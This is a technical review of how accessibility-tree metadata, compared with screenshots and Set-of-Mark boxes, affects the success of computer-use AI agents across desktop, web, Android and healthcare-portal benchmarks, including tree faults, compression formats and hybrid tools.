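| HealthAdminBench (135 tasks) | Healthcare web portals | Changes | Claude Opus 4.6, with guidance | 14.8% | 51.9% | – | – |

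### Desktop programs

DSAgentBench offers the cleanest comparison because the model writes the same kind of mouse and keyboard code in both conditions, and only one condition adds the names, types, states and boxes of the controls. Besides the seven models in the table, Rahman and colleagues tested two that scored under 5% and changed by less than a point. Eight of the nine models did better with the accessibility tree, and the median gain across all nine was about 5 points.

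The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 is about 17 more completed tasks each. A difference of that size in a single model could be partly luck, though repeat runs of the tree condition for two models changed the scores by less than a point. The agreement across models is more convincing. However, several other scores do not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 275, so those comparisons may rest on partly different sets of tasks.

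The exception, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, lost 1.5 points, a drop too small to need an explanation. OpenAI trained it to work from screenshots, which may be why the tree didn't help.

WindowsWorld also keeps the answer format the same. Besides task success, Li and colleagues report an intermediate score, which is the share of a task's subgoals (such as opening the right file) that the agent reached. Another AI model judges each subgoal from the record of the run, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human reviewers on a sample of 100 tasks.

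The analysis emphasises Gemini 3 Pro, whose intermediate score rose 7.9 points with the tree, from 30.9% to 38.8%. Missing tasks may account for most of this gain. The percentages for Gemini 3 Pro with the tree fit a total of 149 tasks, not 181, and an agent could have completed about 30 of the 32 missing tasks. If those runs failed and were left out, the intermediate score would be about 31.9%, only one point above the screenshot score. A separate breakdown by profession also gives reason to doubt the gain, since Gemini 3 Pro scored lower with the tree in three of the five groups.

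The results for Gemini 3 Flash are consistent with those for the full set of tasks. With the accessibility tree, its intermediate score rose from 43.6% to 50.3%, and it completed 37 tasks instead of 31. With Set-of-Mark's numbered boxes, it completed only 25. The tree and the boxes can therefore have opposite effects on the same model, although both are meant to help it find controls.

### Enterprise websites

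On the EntWorld benchmark, all three agents did worst with only a screenshot. Mo and colleagues conclude that combining the screenshot with the accessibility tree works best, but that holds only for the two agents they fine-tuned. The original Qwen model did better with the tree alone. On OpenProject, one of the benchmark's six systems, adding the screenshot to the tree cut that model's success rate from 49.3% to 23.0%.

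Fine-tuning reversed this effect. Adding the screenshot to the tree raised the fine-tuned agents' average by 15 and 18.5 points. If these agents were trained on both inputs, they would have learned to rely on both. Similarly, a small model in GUI-360° that was fine-tuned to click from screenshots lost half its accuracy when it received metadata. In both cases, the models did best with the input they were probably trained on.

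The screenshot scores on EntWorld may also be too low. The benchmark's agents act by naming an element's ID, and a plain screenshot contains no IDs. The screenshot-only agents must have obtained the IDs in some other way or answered in another form, and either could have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to how well they interpret screenshots.

HealthAdminBench has the largest gap between the screenshot and the tree alone. With guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 20 of the 135 tasks from screenshots and 70 from the tree. But the tree condition differs in several other ways:

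- The model answers with an element's ID instead of coordinates.
- The list covers the whole page, so the model rarely needs to scroll.
- The model gets commands that download or upload a file in a single step. The screenshot agent has no such commands and must move files with clicks and keystrokes.

The last of these could matter a great deal, because many tasks require the agent to move documents between portals, and Bedi and colleagues list avoiding file operations among the main causes of failure.

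Claude Opus 4.6 also completed far more tasks from screenshots with Anthropic's computer-use tool than with the paper's own agent software. It completed 36.3% of tasks, which closes more than half of the gap without using the accessibility tree.

The models tested generally completed more tasks with the accessibility tree than with the screenshot, especially when they also had written guidance on how the portals work. On 35 held-out tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 26% with the tree but no guidance. Without guidance, an agent has to discover some problems with its tools by failing. For example, the basic instructions list a command for choosing an option from a dropdown menu, but the guidance warns that this command doesn't work on these portals and that the agent must click twice instead.

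The benchmark gives every control a stable, readable identifier. Bedi and colleagues point out that real healthcare portals typically lack these, so the tree would probably help less there.

Across the four benchmarks, most models completed a few more tasks in every hundred when researchers added the tree and changed nothing else. The tree probably also contributed to the gains of 17 to 38 points on the web, but so did easier answer formats, extra commands, access to hidden parts of the page or training on the same input. The benchmarks don't show whether trees matter more on websites than on desktops, since none tested the same models on both under the same conditions.

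### Why did GPT-5.2 finish almost nothing?

GPT-5.2 completed between one and three of the WindowsWorld tasks with each input. Li and colleagues report that it completed 1.1% of tasks with the tree and 1.8% with a plain screenshot, so its main problem does not depend on the tree. They nevertheless describe the result with the tree as a "catastrophic failure in reasoning over structured interface data".

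General weakness is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's low score on WindowsWorld. The older GPT-5 completed 24% of DSAgentBench from screenshots and 30% with the accessibility tree, and both benchmarks build on OSWorld and require the same kind of code. GPT-5 solved 53% of DSAgentBench's easy tasks from screenshots, while GPT-5.2 solved 5% of the WindowsWorld tasks that involve only one application. The tasks differ, but the gap is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

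A mix-up of coordinate frames could explain at most part of GPT-5's screenshot score. Jahin and Parvez found that the model often gives coordinates for a shrunken copy of the image. But the accessibility tree normally lists positions in screen pixels, which the model could copy. If frame errors were the only cause, its score should have recovered once it had the tree, but it didn't.

Li and colleagues document another fault, in text entry. The agents type by simulating keystrokes, and the Chinese input method on the test machines sometimes intercepted those keystrokes and turned file names or program code into Chinese characters. All the models shared this environment, and Gemini 3 Flash still completed a fifth of the tasks. The fault could have hurt GPT-5.2 more if that model relied more on typing, but the published results don't include a count.

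The software that reads the model's answers must have accepted at least some of them. Working from screenshots, GPT-5.2 reached 12% of the subgoals in single-application tasks, although some of these may already have been met when the tasks began. With Set-of-Mark, it correctly identified three of the 12 impossible tasks as impossible. An agent that gives up easily would also score well on those tasks, so this result may reflect a tendency to give up.

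The most likely explanation is a poor fit between the model and the test's prompt or software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored near zero on WindowsWorld with every input. Such a mismatch can have a large effect. On HealthAdminBench, GPT-5.4 completed 5.9% of tasks from screenshots with the researchers' software and 26.7% with OpenAI's.

This remains a guess, because the WindowsWorld paper does not include the agents' prompt or the code that parses their answers. The results for GPT-5.2 also contain at least one error. Its average intermediate score with Set-of-Mark is 4.6%, which is higher than any of the three scores being averaged. Running the model again with OpenAI's own computer-use software, and counting the answers the original parser couldn't read, would show whether the fault lies in the model or in the test. Until then, GPT-5.2's score is not good evidence for or against giving a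 model the accessibility tree.

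## When does the metadata fail to help, or do harm?

The accessibility tree can be wrong or incomplete because it depends on work that application developers often skip. A model can also misuse a correct tree, as a small model did in GUI-360° when it lost most of its Excel score after being given a list of controls.

### How a tree can be wrong

The table applies six faults to the Save dialog from the first section. In each case, the model is trying to click Save and uses the tree sensibly.

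| Fault | What the agent finds in the tree | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Missing name | Control 4 is a button without a name | The agent can click it but has to guess what it does |
| Missing control | No entry for Save | The agent has nothing to choose |
| Container instead of control | One entry that spans both Save and Cancel | The centre is at (1090, 626), in the gap between the buttons |
| Covered control | Save, with the correct box, under a warning message | The click lands on the message |
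| Stale entry | Save, where it was before the user moved the dialog | The click lands on whatever is there now |
| Shifted positions | Every box is 40 pixels too high | The click lands at (1044, 586) and opens the "Save as type" list |

Agents that answer with an element ID are especially vulnerable to the last fault, because it sends the click to the wrong place even when the model picks the right control and the software computes the centre correctly.

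In *ScaleCUA*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found many such faults while collecting training data for computer-use agents on desktops, phones and the web. They had a practical reason to look for errors because they needed correct boxes for about 17 million grounding examples. They give examples of the faults but no count.

On Ubuntu, the accessibility trees contained many redundant containers, especially in web-based programs such as Chrome. They also included elements that were completely covered by others. In certain applications, all the positions were shifted by the same amount just after launch. The researchers found by trial and error that a few random interactions with the window corrected the positions, but they don't report the size or cause of the shift.

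Random clicking is a reasonable fix for a program that explores software to collect data, but an agent working on someone's letter can't safely click at random. The agent could instead compare a few boxes with the screenshot before trusting the rest. It could also send a press command directly to the Save control, which doesn't depend on the control's position.

Other systems had their own faults:

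- **Windows** trees didn't show which element was in front, so the collected data included controls underneath an open drop-down list.
- **PyCharm**, a programming tool written in Java, had an incomplete tree when the researchers used the standard Windows interface. The Java Access Bridge, a separate interface for Java programs, returned the full tree. A developer who doesn't know this could conclude that the program has no usable metadata.
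- **macOS** System Settings had no entries for the controls in its right-hand pane. Apple makes this program as well as the accessibility interface, so poor trees aren't confined to small developers.
- **Android** kept controls in the tree after a dialog or side menu had covered them. Liu, Xie and colleagues call these "ghost" targets.

Positions can also be in the wrong units. ScaleCUA had to multiply every macOS box by the display's scale factor to match the screenshot. *TargetFinder* (Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a program for finding controls from pixels, also lists inconsistent display scaling as a cause of mismatches between reported and actual positions. It adds that an accessibility interface sometimes returns a control's container, or even the whole window, instead of the control.

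Filtering an accessibility tree can remove controls that an agent needs. On Windows, ScaleCUA's filters dropped controls with words such as "close" or "save" in their names, because clicking them could interrupt the automatic exploration. On Ubuntu, the exploration program ignored icons and table cells. These choices suited data collection, but a developer who reused the filters in an office agent would remove the Save button and every spreadsheet cell from the tree.

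### Entries that come and go

Wang and colleagues, who built the Hybrid Computer Use interface, point out that items in a long list may be absent from the accessibility tree until the program draws them. If a user's letter is 2,000 rows down in a folder, an agent that searches the tree for its name may find nothing and conclude that the file doesn't exist instead of scrolling to it.

Controls can also move or disappear after the agent reads the tree but before it acts. That interval can be long. *UFO2* (2025) describes a Windows agent whose model took about 10 seconds to make each decision. In one example, the agent planned three clicks, on Paste, Quick Style and Grid Filled. After the second click, the layout changed and Grid Filled disappeared. The software checked the live tree before each click, so it stopped and prompted the model for a new plan.

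A program may replace a control with a new one that has the same name and place in the tree, so Wang and colleagues' software checks the target's identity just before acting and does not substitute a similarly named control. They also warn that AT-SPI, the Linux interface, confirms only that it has invoked an action. It can confirm a press that did not save the letter, so the agent still has to check the result.

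Screenshots go stale in the same way. Clicking at old coordinates is no safer than clicking on an old tree entry, and software can at least check the tree.

### Missing names on Android

The largest recent count of missing metadata comes from phones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 17.4 million interface elements from two Android datasets that researchers use to train and test agents. Rico, from 2017, has about 66,000 screens from more than 9,300 apps. The part of AndroidControl they used, from 2024, has about 50,000 screens from some 700 identifiable apps.

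They looked for content descriptions, the short names that developers give to elements without visible text. Under their rule, a visible element needs a description if it shows no text and is either an image or something the user can operate. Containers and embedded web pages don't count. About 2 million of the 17.4 million elements met these conditions.

| Share with a description, among elements that need one | Rico, 2017 | AndroidControl, 2024 |
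|---|---|---|
| All elements | 17.7% | 57.3% |
| Buttons | 45.3% | 72.3% |
| Images | 9.6% | 58.4% |
| Input controls | 2.2% | 27.2% |

Input controls include text fields, check boxes, switches and pickers. Some text fields have a hint instead, such as "Enter your email", which a screen reader can read aloud. Counting hints raises the figure for input controls in AndroidControl only to 31.0%.

The percentages are lower bounds, because some of the images are decoration and need no description. AndroidControl covers a much smaller set of apps, which were chosen for demonstrating tasks and are probably better maintained, so the percentages don't show that Android apps improved by 40 points in seven years. A high user rating doesn't indicate good metadata. In Rico, apps rated above 4.5 had descriptions on 17.6% of the elements that needed them, compared with 19.4% for apps rated below 3.5.

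Leaving a control unnamed in the accessibility tree does less damage than omitting it. An unnamed button still has a bounding box, so an agent that recognises its icon in the screenshot can match the icon to the tree entry and click accurately, while an agent that reads only the tree has to guess what the button does.

In the recordings, the metadata also seems to misstate which elements can be clicked. For 18% of the taps that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched to elements, the tree marked neither the tapped element nor anything containing it as clickable. Some of these taps may have had no effect, but many agents receive only the elements marked as clickable, so these targets would have been missing from their input.

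All of these figures are for Android. They don't show how complete the trees of Windows, macOS or Linux programs are.

### How complete are desktop trees?

No one seems to have published a comparable count for desktop software. The available figures measure different things.

*Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 33% of the macOS applications investigated offer full accessibility support. This is a share of applications, whereas the Android percentages are shares of elements. An application missing a few labels would presumably fall outside the 33% and still be quite usable for an agent.

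Ben Akouche and colleagues collected older figures from studies of how people point at things on a screen. The researchers in those studies tried to read the size and position of each clicked control from the accessibility interface. One group obtained the bounds of about 22% of targets on Mac OS X and on Linux programs built with the GTK toolkit. On Windows, another group found 74% of targets, and a third reported a precision of 67%. The studies used different methods in different years, so their results can't be used to rank the three systems. The results also cover only the controls that people clicked, not everything on the screen.

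*UFO2* tested a basic version of its agent, which relied on UI Automation to find controls, on the 154 tasks of Windows Agent Arena. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 23.4% of them. A manual review attributed more than 62% of the failures to controls that the agent had not detected. The paper names LibreOffice, a free office suite, as a program whose accessibility tree is particularly incomplete.

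The 62% may overstate how many failures a better tree would have prevented, because the LibreOffice tasks are probably also harder for other reasons. The basic agent completed 22.2% of the office tasks in a Windows version of OSWorld, which mostly use Microsoft's own office programs, and 2.3% of those in Windows Agent Arena, which use LibreOffice. OpenAI's Operator shows nearly the same drop, from 22.2% to 7%, and a poor tree can't explain its result because it works from screenshots alone.

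### When the agent has the tree and still goes wrong

GPT-5.2's near-total failure on WindowsWorld is little evidence that it misuses the tree, because it did just as badly without one. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence. In this diary study, eight blind people used an agent called OLLA on their own Windows computers for three weeks. OLLA works with a screen reader and gives audio feedback after each action. The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, most often Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. Many commands repeated a request with different wording or numbers, so they amount to 304 different tasks.

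At each step, GPT-5 received the command, a screenshot, the UI Automation tree and the recent history. It returned an action and the target's name, type and coordinates, and OLLA carried out the action through UI Automation. GPT-5 therefore made its mistakes with accessibility metadata available, unlike a screenshot-only agent.

GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands and made partial progress on another 34%. Human annotators labelled the causes of the 597 unsuccessful attempts. One attempt can have several labels.

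| Cause | Share of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding error | 24.6% | Looking for Protect Document under the Home tab when it was under Review |
| Hidden path not found | 21.4% | Asked for a 15 by 15 table, stopping at the limit of the visible grid |
| Habitual procedure | 17.1% | Going to the Review tab to insert a comment when the Home tab had the option |
| Falling back on a default | 11.4% | Choosing Normal or Narrow margins when the user wanted custom ones |

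The grounding errors include invented control names, invented control types and coordinates that didn't match the intended element. The paper doesn't count these separately, so 24.6% is not the share of attempts that failed because of a misplaced click.

OLLA's answer format allowed the model to invent controls because it could write any name. Element IDs would have exposed an invented control immediately, but the agent would still have had to work out what to do next. In the Protect Document example, a correct tree for the Home tab would probably list the Review tab but not the command itself. GPT-5 seems to have filled that gap incorrectly from memory.

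Other models had the same problem as GPT-5, which is no longer a current model. Kodandaram and colleagues ran the same commands with four other models, which each completed between 37.9% and 48.5% of them. Across all five models, grounding errors made up 22.6% of the failed attempts. The comparison is slightly uneven because GPT-5 worked on the participants' own computers, while the others started from freshly opened applications.

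Kodandaram and colleagues didn't test a version without the accessibility tree, so we can't tell from their results whether it helped or hurt. They also don't report how often the tree caused a failure. The success rate also depends on what people chose to ask. Some participants avoided banking and personal documents, and some gave up on kinds of tasks that had failed before, which would make the agent look better than it was.

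### What a complete tree leaves undecided

Even when every visible control has an entry with the right name, box and state, the agent may have several plausible targets. An inbox with 50 messages can have 50 buttons named Delete, only one of which deletes the message the user wants to delete. The tree's structure can help, because each button sits inside the row for its message. If software flattens the tree into a list of names and boxes, the model has to work out the rows from the coordinates.

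Many actions need a position inside a control. To make the closing line of a letter bold, the agent first has to select that line, but the list of controls may show the whole document as a single entry with one large box, whose centre is somewhere in the middle of the letter. Accessibility interfaces have separate text functions that can locate individual words if the application supports them, but a list of controls doesn't include that information. For Word, *UFO2* instead gives its agent a command that selects any text matching a phrase.

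The ScaleCUA agent, which works from screenshots, made a related mistake on a phone. It was asked to add text at the top of a note, but typed it wherever the cursor was. A metadata entry for the text field would not have prevented this, because the field was the right target.

Drawings are harder still, because the start and end of a line in a paint program are points on a canvas, not controls. Liu, Zhong and Shi, whose Tactile tools combine several ways of finding a target, mention media timelines as another hard case. A remote desktop window shows only a picture of another computer's screen, so the local accessibility tree may contain one entry for the window and none for the buttons in the picture.

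A complete accessibility tree of the current screen can also omit commands that the program has. *Enabling Uniform Computer Interaction Experience for Blind Users through Large Language Models* (2024) notes that controls in closed submenus typically don't appear in the Windows tree until someone opens the menu. If an agent can't find "Page borders" in the tree, that could mean either that the program lacks the command or that the command is in a closed menu.

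The system in that paper deals with this by exploring each application in advance. A crawler reads the visible controls, operates them to reveal more, and repeats this on whatever appears. It records which action revealed which control. This produces a larger tree that contains a route from the main window to each command.

Such a map could have helped with the hidden paths in the diary study. But a crawler has to operate real controls, some of which delete things or close the program. Menus can also change with the document or the user's selection, so an earlier map may not match the current screen.

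### Can pixels fill the gaps?

People who favour the accessibility tree usually propose looking at the screen too when the tree isn't enough. Liu, Zhong and Shi use accessibility metadata first, then text that software recognises in the screenshot, and finally the model's own reading of the image. Wang and colleagues let the model request a screenshot when the tree lacks something.

The idea of generating accessibility metadata from pixels predates AI agents. *Screen Recognition* (2021) describes software that does this for phone apps. Blind users gave apps an average usability rating of 2.08 with Apple's ordinary screen reader and 3.73 with the generated metadata, and all of them discovered elements they hadn't known were there. *Screen2AX* applies the approach to macOS and rebuilds the hierarchy as well as the individual controls.

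*UFO2* reports the most direct test for agents, comparing controls from UI Automation, controls that the OmniParser-v2 program found in the screenshot, and a merged list of both.

| Model and benchmark | UI Automation | OmniParser-v2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Windows Agent Arena | 23.4% | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| o1, Windows Agent Arena | 25.3% | 20.8% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, OSWorld tasks for Windows | 22.4% | 14.3% | 22.4% |
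| o1, OSWorld tasks for Windows | 24.5% | 14.3% | 28.6% |

The merged list was never worse than the tree alone, but the gains ranged from only zero to five tasks. On Windows Agent Arena, the agent used it to complete only about one in ten of the tasks that had failed because of undetected controls. Either OmniParser missed many of the same controls, or the agent failed for another reason once it had them.

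Newer detectors are better. Ben Akouche and colleagues tested TargetFinder on 52 screenshots of modern desktop programs and websites. It found 84% of the controls, and 94% of its boxes were correct. OmniParser found 65%, and 75% of its boxes were correct. But on older software, TargetFinder found only 67% of the controls, and 72% of its boxes were correct. Older programs are also among the most likely to have a poor accessibility tree, and so to need a detector. A detected box doesn't include the control's name, state or operations, so the model or another program has to supply them.

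Liu, Zhong and Shi gave their tools to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and measured its success on whole macOS tasks, grouped by the quality of the applications' metadata. Success rose from 45.2% to 55.3% where the metadata was good, and from 27.8% to 33.3% where it was limited. The percentages for limited metadata fit a group of 36 tasks in which the number completed went from 10 to 12, and two more tasks are too few to show that the fallback works.

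Using pixels as a fallback also requires the agent to notice that something is missing, and a list with a missing control looks just like a complete one. CUA Driver, an open-source interface that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, therefore sends a screenshot with every tree. The model can then see a canvas or an unlabelled icon, but not a command in a closed menu, which is absent from the screenshot too. In one of the diary study's failures, GPT-5 had both and still told the user that Word had no option for custom margins.

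## How should the metadata be given to the model?

A developer with access to an accessibility tree must decide how much of it to send, in what form, and whether to add an image. In one test on OSWorld, a shorter, better organised list cut the input to 22% of its original length and raised a model's success rate from 15.6% to 20.7%. Other tests suggest that numbered boxes on a screenshot work poorly unless the model also gets text describing what the boxes contain.

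### One dialog in four formats

Suppose the Save dialog from the first section is open on top of the letter. A **full tree**, invented and shortened here, might look like this:

```
window "letter - Editor"
    document "letter"
        paragraph "Dear Ms Hill, thank you for ..."  at (410, 180)  size (1100, 300)
    dialog "Save"
        panel
            edit field "File name"  value "letter"  at (760, 520)  size (416, 28)
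            ...
            button "Save"    enabled  at (1004, 612)  size (80, 28)
            button "Cancel"  enabled  at (1096, 612)  size (80, 28)
```

The indentation shows which control is inside which. To answer in coordinates, the model has to find the Save line and calculate the button's centre from its corner and size.

A **flat list** has one line per element and no indentation:

```
paragraph    Dear Ms Hill, thank you for ...  (410, 180)   (1100, 300)
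edit field   File name                        (760, 520)   (416, 28)
...
button       Save                             (1004, 612)  (80, 28)
button       Cancel                           (1096, 612)  (80, 28)
```

The arithmetic is the same, but nothing in the list shows that the dialog is in front of the letter.

A **filtered list with element IDs** leaves out the letter and the positions:

```
1  edit field  File name      contains "letter"
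2  combo box   Save as type   collapsed
3  check box   Keep a backup  unchecked
4  button      Save           enabled
5  button      Cancel         enabled
```

The model answers "4", and software looks up the position.

A **Set-of-Mark image** puts the same numbers on the screenshot, next to boxes drawn around the controls. To click Save, the model has to recognise the button in the picture and read its number. On a crowded screen, that number can be close to several controls.

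Developers can combine these formats. By default, the Hermes agent from Nous Research gives the model a screenshot and a numbered list, without drawing the numbers on the image. Its documentation recommends clicking by number because this is more reliable than pixel coordinates for every model.

### Numbered boxes work better with text

*OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4V could pick the right number from a Set-of-Mark image. Each of the 112 tasks described one control, such as the settings button. In one condition the model received only the marked image, and in the other it also received a list giving the text or a short description of each box.

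| Boxes on the screen | Image alone | Image and list |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 91.3% | 100% |
| 10 to 40 | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| More than 40 | 62.0% | 90.0% |
| All tasks | 70.5% | 93.8% |

The list helped most on crowded screens, where the model often matched a control to the wrong number.

Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue (2024), in *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance*, compared formats on whole web tasks.

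| Input | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Set-of-Mark image and text list | 64.2% | 74.1% |
| Plain screenshot and text list | 50.0% | – |
| Text list alone | 46.3% | 38.9% |
| Set-of-Mark image alone | 3.7% | 38.9% |
| Set-of-Mark image and shuffled text list | 37.0% | 44.4% |

Shuffling the list left every entry intact but lowered Gemini's performance about as much as removing the text of all the page's elements, which gave 35.2%. A web page's order usually keeps related elements, such as a label and its field, together, so a developer who filters a list should preserve that order.

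These percentages are consistent with a set of only 54 tasks. Chi and colleagues also chose tasks that an earlier agent had completed with the marked image and the list, which favours that combination. On WindowsWorld in 2026, Gemini 3 Flash did worse with boxes than with the tree and a plain screenshot, so the case for drawing them is weaker than the table suggests. Both studies support including text, so the case for that is stronger.

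### What a long list costs and what a short one loses

*A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flat lists OSWorld gives its agents average 8,758 tokens per screen, ranging from 820 for basic operating-system tasks to 30,181 for Calc, the LibreOffice spreadsheet. An agent that kept every list in its context would accumulate about 131,000 tokens over 15 steps.

Much of the metadata's token count can come from the format it is written in. Wang and colleagues, who built Hybrid Computer Use, found that the metadata for one window of the note-taking program Obsidian took 30,526 tokens in the XML that OSWorld 2.0 supplies and 1,237 in their own format. Removing redundant entries explains little of the difference, because their format took 1,374 tokens before the removal and 1,201 after, not counting headers. However, different programs collected the two accessibility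 trees, so the contents may not have been identical.

Long lists also make the right entry harder to pick out. A language model distributes a fixed amount of attention over its input. If the right entry scores Δ higher than each of *n* others, its share is

*e*^Δ / (*e*^Δ + *n*)

With Δ = 5, the right control gets about 70% of the attention on a screen with 64 controls, the average for PowerPoint in GUI-360°, and 27% on a screen with 410, the average for Excel. This calculation is simplified, because models apply attention many times and can learn to separate entries by a wider margin. That may be why larger models handled Excel's lists better than a small one.

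Cutting the list short can remove controls the model needs. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) describes a web agent that cuts off the tree at a fixed number of tokens. In the Save dialog, the buttons come last, so keeping only the first three controls would remove both Save and Cancel.

Listing only the controls a user can operate avoids this but removes plain text, which may be a field's only label. When Chi and colleagues removed such text from the list, Gemini's success rate fell from 64.0% to 57.4%.

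Trimming the metadata may hurt stronger models more. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared a compact accessibility tree with a page's full HTML and found that more capable models made better use of the extra information. The tree was indented and the HTML used tags, so the difference in notation could explain part of the result.

### A11y-Compressor

Takeshita and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's flat lists with fixed rules in three stages.

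**Detecting dialogs.** The software compares the current list with the one from the previous step. If more than 30% of the earlier elements in the main area are still there, allowing for scrolling, it treats the screen as the same and any new elements as a possible dialog. It then adds up points:

- 2 for each new element of a type such as dialog or menu
- extra points for controls with names such as Save or Cancel
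- 1 if at least six elements are new
- minus 0.5 for each image, label or similar element

The software treats a change as a dialog if its total is 1 or more. The Save dialog would easily reach that total, but so would six links that load late on an otherwise unchanged page. When the software has no earlier list of the same screen, it looks for words such as "cookie" instead.

To remove redundancy, the software drops elements that don't belong to the application and merges duplicate entries for the same control. It shortens long paragraphs to the text around words from the user's request, or to their opening characters if none of those words appear. It replaces each element's corner position and size with its centre point.

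The software groups elements by layout. It sorts them from top left to bottom right and puts them under headings, using separate rules for each application. Takeshita and colleagues based their rules on 145 screens that were not part of the test.

The Save dialog would come out roughly like this:

```
MODAL:
edit field "File name" @ (968, 534)
combo box "Save as type" @ (968, 574)
check box "Keep a backup" @ (830, 626)
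button "Save" @ (1044, 626)
button "Cancel" @ (1136, 626)

CONTENT:
paragraph "Dear Ms Hill, thank you for ..." @ (960, 330)
```

The model can now see that the dialog is in front, and it can copy the centre of the button instead of calculating it.

The evaluation used one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 358 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 15 steps. Each task was run twice and counted as completed if either run succeeded. One of the comparison methods, LineRetriever, uses a small language model to select the lines that seem relevant to the task.

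| Input | Average tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | – | 7.0% |
| Flat list | 8,758 | 15.6% |
| LineRetriever | 3,096 | 15.1% |
| A11y-Compressor | 1,910 | 20.7% |

The 5.1-point gain over the flat list is 18 more completed tasks. It did not come mainly from the applications with the longest lists. In Calc, the input shrank by 89%, but completed tasks rose only from zero to two out of 46. In Writer, the LibreOffice word processor, the input shrank by 44% and completed tasks rose from two to seven out of 23.

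In the ablation, Takeshita and colleagues applied each stage alone. Dialog detection and grouping each scored 13.4%, and redundancy removal scored 15.6%, the same as the original list. They conclude that the stages work in combination. This is plausible, because an agent that gets past a dialog can still fail at the next step. But they did not test versions with only one stage removed, so the results don't show which stages the gain depends on.

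Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Grouping alone completed five Calc tasks, more than the full method, but it completed none of the 15 tasks in the Thunderbird email program, while the full method completed seven. The researchers don't report how much scores varied between runs. The evidence that this model can manage with about a fifth of the input is stronger than the evidence that compression improves its performance. The researchers expect larger commercial models to benefit too, but have not tested any.

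### HobbyLM and its limit of 45 controls

A very small model has to work with much less text. *HobbyLM* (Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan, 2026) describes a model with 500 million parameters that operates Windows programs without seeing the screen. It reads one line per control, listing its type, name and state, and picks one of 12 actions. It identifies the target by name and type, as in "click the button Save", so it needs neither coordinates nor element IDs.

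The model's context holds 2,048 tokens, and 58% of trees with 100 elements did not fit. The developers therefore limited every list to 45 elements in both training and use, putting those a user can operate first. The cap would remove about 30% of the controls on an average PowerPoint screen in GUI-360° and 89% of those on an average Excel screen.

To make training examples, Ganesan and colleagues had Google's Gemini write instructions for invented screens and for 28 accessibility trees from real Windows programs. Software then checked every action against the screen's tree, rejecting actions on elements that weren't there and correcting wrong control types. An agent could run the same check before each real click, although Ganesan and colleagues describe it only as part of preparing the data.

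On held-out examples from real applications, the model's answer matched the reference exactly in 78.4% of cases. It did better at choosing the target, scoring 95.5% for names. Most mismatches involved ambiguous values. For example, when the instruction was "give it a minute", the model output a wait of 60 seconds, while the reference was 7.

These tests compare single answers with a reference and don't measure whether the agent can finish a task in a live program. Because the agent can't recover from a wrong step, it would complete about 30% of five-step tasks at 78.4% accuracy per step, and about 79% at 95.5%. The instructions were written for controls in the trees, so the tests don't show what happens when the right control is missing or the cap has removed it. The agent also can't distinguish an inbox's identical Delete buttons by name and type alone.

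### Choosing between the tree, recognised text and pixels

Tactile (Liu and colleagues) and Hybrid Computer Use both combine several ways of finding and operating a control. Tactile has a fixed order of preference, while Hybrid Computer Use lets the model choose.

Tactile collects the accessibility tree and, if needed, text recognised in the screenshot. It merges entries that seem to describe the same target, such as a button in the tree and the word "Save" at the same place in the image. It then ranks the candidates by properties such as whether they are visible, enabled and clearly named, and gives the model a short list.

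If Save supports a press command, Tactile sends that command. If the accessibility tree has no usable entry but the word "Save" is visible, Tactile clicks the centre of the word. Otherwise, the model has to choose a point from the image.

With Tactile, the Codex agent's success rate on macOS tasks rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. Liu and colleagues also ran four agents on 96 tasks.

| Agent | Tasks completed without Tactile | Tasks completed with Tactile |
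|---|---|---|
| Codex | 37 | 48 |
| Claude Code | 32 | 42 |
| OpenCode | 32 | 39 |
| Goose | 40 | 42 |

The right-hand column is an upper bound. It counts a task as completed if the agent succeeded in any of three settings, one of them without Tactile, so the score could not fall, and extra attempts alone could have raised it. Liu and colleagues did not test the system with one method removed, so nobody knows how much the press commands or the recognised text contributed.

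Hybrid Computer Use includes such a test. It gives the model tools for running code, operating controls through the accessibility tree, and using screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 three times on 361 OSWorld tasks in each configuration and compared Hybrid Computer Use with CUA Driver, which also offers both the tree and the screen.

| Configuration | Average score | Steps per task | Input tokens per task |
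|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Computer Use | 65.6% | 28.6 | 0.94 million |
| Without screenshots and mouse | 66.1% | 32.2 | 0.91 million |
| Without the accessibility tools | 62.8% | 33.3 | 1.05 million |
| Without the written guide | 64.0% | 33.5 | 0.96 million |
| CUA Driver | 62.3% | 40.7 | 2.18 million |

Removing the accessibility tools lowered the score in all three runs, while removing screenshots made no consistent difference. But every configuration kept the code tools, which can do many tasks without clicking. The accessibility tree might therefore matter more to an agent that can only use the graphical interface.

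The guide explains when to use each tool and how to write the requests. It cut the share of malformed requests to the desktop tools from 17.4% to 1.4%. A good format may therefore help little until the model has learned to use it.

Three other models also scored higher with Hybrid Computer Use than with CUA Driver: Claude Opus 5.5 by 2.9 points, Grok 4.7 by 6.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12.9. Because both systems provide the tree, these gains come from how the agent receives and uses it. Hybrid Computer Use sends a shorter list instead of CUA Driver's tree and screenshot, accepts several actions at once and reports what changed afterwards. The cross-model comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Part of Gemini's gain probably comes from needing fewer steps, since it hit the 100-step limit on 148 tasks with CUA Driver and on 93 with Hybrid Computer Use.

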